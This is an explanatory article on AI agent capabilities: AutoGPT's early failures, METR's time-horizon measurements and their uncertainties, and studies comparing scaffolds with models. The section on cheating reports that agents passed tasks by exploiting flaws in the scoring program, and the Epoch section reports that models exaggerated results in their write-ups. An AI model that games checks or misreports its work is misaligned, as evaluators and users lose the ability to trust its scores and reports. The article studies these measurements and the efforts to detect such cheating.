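In April 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT's release, Thane Ruthenis blamed the model in a comment on Herd's post. Ruthenis argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to "orient itself to reality", even a crude scaffold should have been enough to show it. A cleverer scaffold might improve the results somewhat, but was unlikely to create an ability that the model lacked. If this is right, better scaffolds around GPT-4 should bring modest gains, and putting a sufficiently capable model in a simple loop should bring much larger ones.

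Ruthenis also took AutoGPT's failure as evidence that connecting GPT models together would never produce AGI. Ruthenis suspected that the models' internal architecture was missing something, but acknowledged that the approach might work with GPT-5 or a later model, or with a cleverer setup.

Vladimir Nesov replied that GPT-4 couldn't learn from new facts that didn't fit in its context window, so the details of the software that compensated for this might be crucial. I think this is a good objection because even a very capable model needs the relevant facts in its prompt.

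*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, criticizes AutoGPT for starting a subagent without giving it the results of the previous operation.

Sarah Constantin, whose argument Mowshowitz summarises, thought that a truly dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stay the same when its way of describing the world changes. Constantin thought neither was close. Mowshowitz replied that a working world model has to include causes, so models of cause and effect should arrive as world models improve, and that years of tinkering with scaffolds could probably provide stable enough goals.

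The third explanation was that nobody had trained the models for this kind of work. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter below Herd's post, pointed out that specialised training had made ChatGPT a much better chatbot than the underlying GPT-3 model, and he expected training for use in a scaffold to help agents in the same way. Borretti lists this among five possible explanations, alongside models that weren't good enough yet and scaffolds that were too general or too simple. Kinniment and colleagues also expected further training to produce substantially better agents, even if it didn't target their tasks. If this explanation is right, a model should do much better after practising long tasks, even if its general knowledge stays about the same.

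### Why imitation was not enough

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) explains the missing training with an experiment in which computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by imitating his driving. Ross stayed near the middle of the track, so the network got few examples of how to return from the edge. When it drifted slightly, it was in a situation it had rarely seen in training, so it made a larger mistake and eventually drove off the track.

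Ross then let the network drive and recorded what a human would have done in each situation it got into. This gave the network examples of recovering from its own mistakes, and after a few laps of this training it could stay on the track.

Early language models learned mainly by predicting the next word in human-written text, which contains few records of an agent recovering from its own false report of an upload. Understanding AI suggests that AutoGPT and BabyAGI drifted as Ross's car did, with each small mistake making the next more likely. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, but it fits what Piltch and METR observed.

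People can't correct every mistake a language model might make, so AI companies needed automatic feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, and then a program or another model scores the result. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model practises in situations that its own earlier choices, including bad ones, have created.

### What happened next

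Most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI. During 2024, AI companies moved a growing share of their training budgets to the stages after next-word prediction, including reinforcement learning. In the second half of that year, agents began to complete complex tasks consistently. In early 2024, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a product that would write a whole application from one request, but the models' code wasn't accurate enough. After testing the new models released mid-year, its developers decided the product was possible, and it became Bolt.new.

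In a later comment, written around the turn of 2025, Herd acknowledged that progress had been slower than expected, partly because step-by-step reasoning didn't work as well by default as Herd had assumed. Improving it took specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Herd also gave two other reasons. Agents had difficulty reading web pages as code, which newer agents avoided by looking at images of the page, and companies had put more effort into improving models than into improving agents.

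This history fits the second and third explanations better than the first. A year of work on scaffolds didn't turn GPT-4 into a reliable general agent, whereas newer models worked in loops that were often simpler than AutoGPT's. Codex and Claude Code don't require self-criticism at every step or use a separate function to reorder a task list. Scaffolds still mattered, and Yang and colleagues found that a better interface helped GPT-4 Turbo fix more bugs. But scaffolds didn't bring the large general gains that Herd had predicted for existing models.

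The second and third explanations are harder to separate, because training is one way of making a model more capable. Ruthenis was right that a better model could succeed with a simple scaffold. The stronger suspicion, that language models lacked some necessary internal structure, is less convincing as an explanation of why agents failed at ordinary tasks, because the successful models were still first trained to predict the next word. However, Ruthenis was mainly concerned with AGI, which is much harder to achieve than building a website.

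The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning made the difference, because companies improved other parts of their models in the same period. Understanding AI describes a more controlled comparison, a 2025 experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They trained copies of the same model further, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar problems, the models trained by imitation got worse with more training, while those trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar ones.

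None of this establishes whether the early agents failed because of poor world models or poor decision-making. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning looks for weights $\theta$ that give the highest average score:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)].$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of a whole attempt, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the weights produce, and $R(\tau)$ is the score. The formula has no separate terms for tracking the state, predicting consequences and choosing well. Training can change all three at once because they depend on the same weights, and you can't tell from a higher score which of them improved.

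For example, training that rewards finishing five tutorials would discourage BabyAGI from restarting at task one, whether it restarted because it had lost track of its earlier work or because it tended to make new lists.

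## How long and how hard are the tasks agents complete today?

When METR gave four agents twelve tasks in 2023, it could only report how many tasks each agent completed. Such counts become less useful as agents improve, because weak agents fail almost every task and strong ones pass almost every task. In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which puts very different agents on one scale. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

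The 50% horizon has grown from under four minutes for the original GPT-4 to about a working week for the newest models. These figures are for tasks that a computer program can score. Agents do much worse at work that needs judgement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

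To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid skilled professionals to do them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. The paper uses more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For three attempts, this is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. One very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

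Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that give a score instead, Kwa and colleagues count an attempt as a success if it reaches a threshold meant to represent human performance. For the eight-hour machine learning tasks, for example, the threshold was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, they fit a curve to each agent's results:

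$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ is the agent's predicted chance of success. The fit chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's results. When $t = h$, the difference between the logarithms is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, as METR shows in a March 2026 post:

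$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose three engineers complete a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up. The geometric mean is two hours, and the failed attempt doesn't count. Now suppose an agent attempts this task and many others, and the best fit is $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$. The formula then simplifies to $p = 1/(1 + t/h)$, with these results:

| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
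|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a flatter curve ($\beta = 0.8$), the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real agents were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

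### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look things up less and can often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. Choi's agent worked for about 25 hours on its design program, but that running time doesn't show how long a person would have needed.

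Agents tend to succeed consistently on some tasks near their time horizon and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running an agent again on a task it has failed may therefore help less than its horizon suggests.

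The people METR timed were also new to the work, more like a freelancer or a new employee than someone who knows the project well. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using real changes to METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Finally, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried.

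### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes by early 2025. Over that period the longest horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, because o3's horizon was well above the trend.

They also read some of the failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, much as AutoGPT's users had described. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, followed this pattern. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. But o1 was failing at harder tasks, so this doesn't show that it gave up more readily.

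By January 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks, so METR enlarged the set. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours, compared with 14 before. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Horizons therefore appeared to have doubled every 131 days since 2023, rather than every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

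| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

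The enlarged set was soon too easy as well. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR tested that model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

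METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the original seven-month trend. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the working week is not directly comparable with the hours in the table.

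Anthropic's newer models continue to do better on this sort of work. In a November summary, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on one machine learning task and on information from Anthropic. It did not think the model was likely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Why the estimates are imprecise

Kwa wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that many people overstate how precise these measurements are. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which recalculates the horizon thousands of times, each time on a random sample of the real tasks and attempts, with repeats allowed. If a few tasks strongly affect the horizon, the results vary widely between samples.

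METR's task set has few very long tasks. As of March 2026, it had none longer than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A few long tasks can therefore change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. In METR's March post, leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the set, reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of eight-hour machine learning tasks, three of which Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

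Easy tasks can distort the result too. METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The real model's occasional failures at very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 80% at shorter task lengths and to 50% at longer ones than it would without those failures.

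The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably the most overestimated, which would make the best agents look better than they are. Correcting for this might reduce their 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

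*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also includes attempts in which the human failed, which METR ignores when it calculates a task's length. If several people give up on a task, like the two-hour task above that a fourth engineer couldn't finish, it is probably harder than the successful attempts alone would indicate. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them.

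ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the errors grew with the length of the task. For example, METR might have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

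Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability of each model, while $\beta$ and $f$ are the same for all models. The only restriction on $f$ is that it cannot decrease as tasks get longer. In a more elaborate version, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty based on which models had solved it.

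The fitted curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fit, the curve predicted success better than a straight line on all twelve measures.

The overall trend still holds. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart seems to be a good record of how fast models are improving, even where its vertical axis is a poor guide to the length of task they can do. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks, where the curve could flatten again or steepen.

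Predicting future horizons from past ones is even harder. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Cheating and token budgets

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by finding a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review, correcting the scores where needed. Because there are few long tasks, these scoring decisions can largely determine the result. In METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task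 in Time Horizon 1.1, so the upper estimate requires extending the curve far beyond the data.

The horizon also depends on the token budget, the amount of text that an agent may read and write during one attempt. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that horizons grow as this budget increases. Long tasks usually need more steps, and an agent that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was making progress. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, sets a token limit for each attempt, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. A horizon therefore measures a model together with a particular scaffold and budget.

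### Work that needs judgement

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, but much real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically.

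The November 2026 update includes tasks that need this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

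Results are getting better, however. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few such tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them.

Newsroom America connects the weakness to reinforcement learning, which works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. A model gets much less practice at such choices if each one takes months to judge.

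When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's short account doesn't explain why.

### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. According to Faisal's account of the article, the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times higher for Google's model and 33 times higher for OpenAI's.

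The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The higher figures Naam uses are time horizons that others extrapolated from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements. The two kinds of horizon may also be based on how long tasks take different groups of people. If the companies' figures refer to employees who already know the work, a task that takes them nine minutes could take the kind of contractor METR hires between 45 minutes and nearly three hours, judging by METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. That would explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. OpenAI reported in November that its models did less well on tasks from its own employees than on those in METR's original set.

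In another test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI actually do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

Outside software, METR has compared time horizons on nine benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics and self-driving cars. The horizons grew at broadly similar rates but differed greatly in length, and METR expects those for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some areas, the measure may not work at all, because a time horizon has little meaning if models do as well on one-hour tasks as on ten-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own finding that the time humans took was a poor guide to whether models could answer questions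 about videos, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a wide range of tasks from the labour market.

### Research and open mathematical problems

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed. Feedback on this task is slow because the models have to run an experiment to test each idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, although each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

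In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

In mathematics, a model has done work that was clearly harder than most of METR's software tasks, with very little human guidance. In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The company posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, so its method can't rate open problems, which nobody has solved.

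A task can be extremely hard for people and still suit a model better than ordinary office work. One likely reason is that mathematicians and computer programs can check proofs, so companies can train models to produce them. Another is that a mathematical problem can fit entirely in the prompt and doesn't change while the model works on it, so valid steps stay valid. By contrast, an agent developing a training method has to predict what an experiment will do, read the results correctly, remember what it has already tried and decide which idea to test next.

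## How much depends on the scaffold and how much on the model?

Every score in the last section measures a model and a scaffold together. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one and keeping the other fixed. A better model usually makes a large difference. Changing the scaffold often has almost no effect, at least among well-made scaffolds, but for some combinations of model and scaffold it nearly doubles the number of tasks an agent completes.

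### Different models in the same scaffold

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with hidden tests that the repaired code must pass. In the results that Guo and colleagues collected in June 2026, SWE-agent with extra tools solved 49.0% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The first and last of these models came out only about seven months apart. Scores kept rising with later models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Codex's score rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5. Most of these figures come from public leaderboards, where entries can also differ in their reasoning settings and software versions.

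Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a more controlled test with newer models. They took the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which should take a person at least an hour, and cut the agents off from the internet. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The table covers four of the seven models and shows how many of the 45 tasks each one passed. Where a cell has several numbers, Liu and Han repeated the same combination with nothing changed.

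| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

In every scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 passed more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The gap is smaller between more similar models, and the Qwen model is small enough that Liu and Han ran it themselves. They cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by up to 16.8 percentage points across twelve models in one scaffold and by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model.

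### The same model in different scaffolds

The scores in the table vary much less between scaffolds than between models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 36 and 38 tasks in every scaffold, including mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and doesn't manage its context.

METR reached a similar result in February 2026. Some readers had doubted its time horizons because they expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better than METR's own general scaffolds. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, which rates several proposed actions before each step. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be somewhat better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

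METR allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's results were still rising as it neared its limit, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. Some failures had more to do with carelessness than with the token limit. In one task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times ran an automatic script that used up most of its queries without printing the results.

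METR's test covered only two models and relatively few long tasks, so it could have missed a moderate difference. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted that it would double the horizon. The scoring program also rejected some correct answers at first because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found these answers by reading the records of tasks on which the products did unusually badly, and rescored them.

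Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. On the 45 hard tasks, each typically changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The exceptions involved OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard ones.

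Other studies found much larger differences. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 67 office tasks in ten languages. A single task might have instructions in Korean, log files in Chinese and manuals in English. Claude Opus 4.8's best of three runs scored 0.698 out of 1 in Codex and 0.923 in Claude Code, with two other scaffolds in between. Taking the best of the three attempts at each task instead narrows the gap to 0.786 against 0.927, so bad luck in individual attempts may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

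Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the better model depended on the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Solved by Claude Opus 5 | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
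| PI | 19 | 38 |
| The model company's own | 31 | 35 |

They ran each combination only once, so a difference of a few tasks means little. But if a second run changed 13% of the outcomes here too, about eight tasks would change, some for the better and some for the worse. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 17-task gap between Claude's best and worst results.

### Scaffolds for memory and task state

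The scaffolds so far are general products. Two other studies tested additions meant specifically for long tasks, and got opposite results.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared a ReAct loop with the same loop plus a notebook. The model could add notes at any time, and the scaffold put all of them into every later prompt. Ten open-weight models each attempted 396 tasks three times with each scaffold. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, Khanal and colleagues class the notebook's effect as neutral for four models and harmful for six. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71 on a score that gives credit for finished parts of a task.

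The paper's conclusion that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" on long tasks is too strong. Four of the results were neutral, and a loss of 0.03 counts as neutral for one model but harmful for two others. The agents also had only 120,000 input tokens per attempt, a small fraction of what METR allows. Writing a note takes a step, and every later call includes the note again, so under a tight limit the notebook leaves less of the budget for the task. The result is little evidence about an agent with a large budget and a few well-organised files, such as the one Choi ran for 25 hours.

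Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, also keep a written record, but the model that does the work isn't allowed to update it. Their scaffold repeats three steps:

1. A manager reads the original task and a list of requirements, files and known facts, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It then defines one subtask and the conditions for finishing it. It has no access to the computer itself.
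2. An executor, such as Claude Code, does this subtask in a new conversation. Afterwards the scaffold discards the conversation and keeps a short report.
3. An auditor inspects the computer without changing anything. The manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it, whatever the executor's report claims.

In one test, an agent had to analyse network traffic in a program whose dialog box had stopped responding. Claude Code, running on its own, noticed this but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager recorded the failure and which evidence was still missing, and later executors collected that evidence in another way. Both setups used Qwen 3.7-Plus, but the score on the task was 0.59 for Claude Code alone and 0.92 with the harness.

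| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary scaffold | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, desktop work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | not reported |
| WeaveBench, desktop and command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

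The threefold improvement in the first row is small in absolute terms, from three completed tasks to nine out of 108. The comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary agent could only operate the screen, one action at a time, while the new one could also use the command line. WeaveBench provides better evidence because both agents used the same model and Claude Code did the work in both, though the new scaffold used more than twice as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold raised the score by 7.5 points while using fewer tokens, so extra tokens can't explain that gain.

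The two studies are compatible. The notebook stores whatever the model writes, including its mistakes, and grows with every note. Ma and colleagues' record is short, and an independent check keeps most false claims of success out of it. But their scaffold also divides the task into pieces and starts a fresh conversation for each. Nobody can tell how much the record itself contributes without runs that leave out one part at a time.

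### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains some of the disagreement. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and most published comparisons test each model and scaffold together only once. Comparisons drawn from public leaderboards are even less reliable. Among 20 models submitted to Terminal-Bench 2.0 in at least three scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst results, but the submissions also differed in their prompts, versions and budgets. One of the survey's widest ranges on SWE-bench Verified, from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently mixes two versions of the model.

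How much the scaffold helps also depends on the type of task. A bug report in SWE-bench usually needs a small change to existing code, which a capable model can work out using a command line. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten models with their reasoning mode switched off. OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models on bug reports and the stronger ones on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. They then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Dedicated file tools and subagents designed for the type of task gave the steadiest gains, while context compression and general-purpose subagents could make results worse. All the parts together added 6 to 7 points for the two models they tested this way.

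But task type doesn't fully explain how much the scaffold matters. Liu and Han found only small differences in spreadsheet editing and data analysis as well as in bug fixing. Ma and colleagues suggest that their scaffold helps most when the hard part is keeping many dependent pieces of work in order, and least when a task depends on one hard step, such as doing mathematics or reading an image. On WeaveBench, the scaffold added 60 points on design tasks but less than 6 on ordinary desktop tasks, where the model already completed 83%.

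Unequal budgets explain part of the gains in Ma and colleagues' first and third rows, and a tight budget probably made the notebook look worse than it is. Budget differences don't explain the reversal between Claude and GPT. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in PI than in DeepSeek Harness, at less than a quarter of the cost per attempt.

Another possibility is that companies train their models to work in their own scaffolds. Results from WeaveBench's makers, reproduced by Ma and colleagues, fit this well. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but only 13.2% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Liu and Han cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another.

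The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT never did best in Codex. On *PolyWorkBench*, GPT-5.5 also did slightly better in a third-party scaffold than in Codex. Training for one scaffold may therefore explain some of the large gaps, but it doesn't reliably predict which scaffold will work best.

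Some models may look badly suited to a scaffold because of how researchers connected the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

When researchers traced a large difference to its cause, they often found one specific fault. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B when the model's replies hit the length limit, because OpenCode didn't let the model continue them. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs in the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly asked for an edit without including the required text. Kimi K3 avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has different editing tools.

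PI lets a command run indefinitely unless the model sets a time limit. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in a picture and left out the instruction to close the image editor. In PI, the command never returned, and the attempt ended at the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the model made the same mistake, but the scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout to the model. The model then identified the missing instruction, found that the editor had already saved the picture, and finished successfully. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may partly explain why it did so well there.

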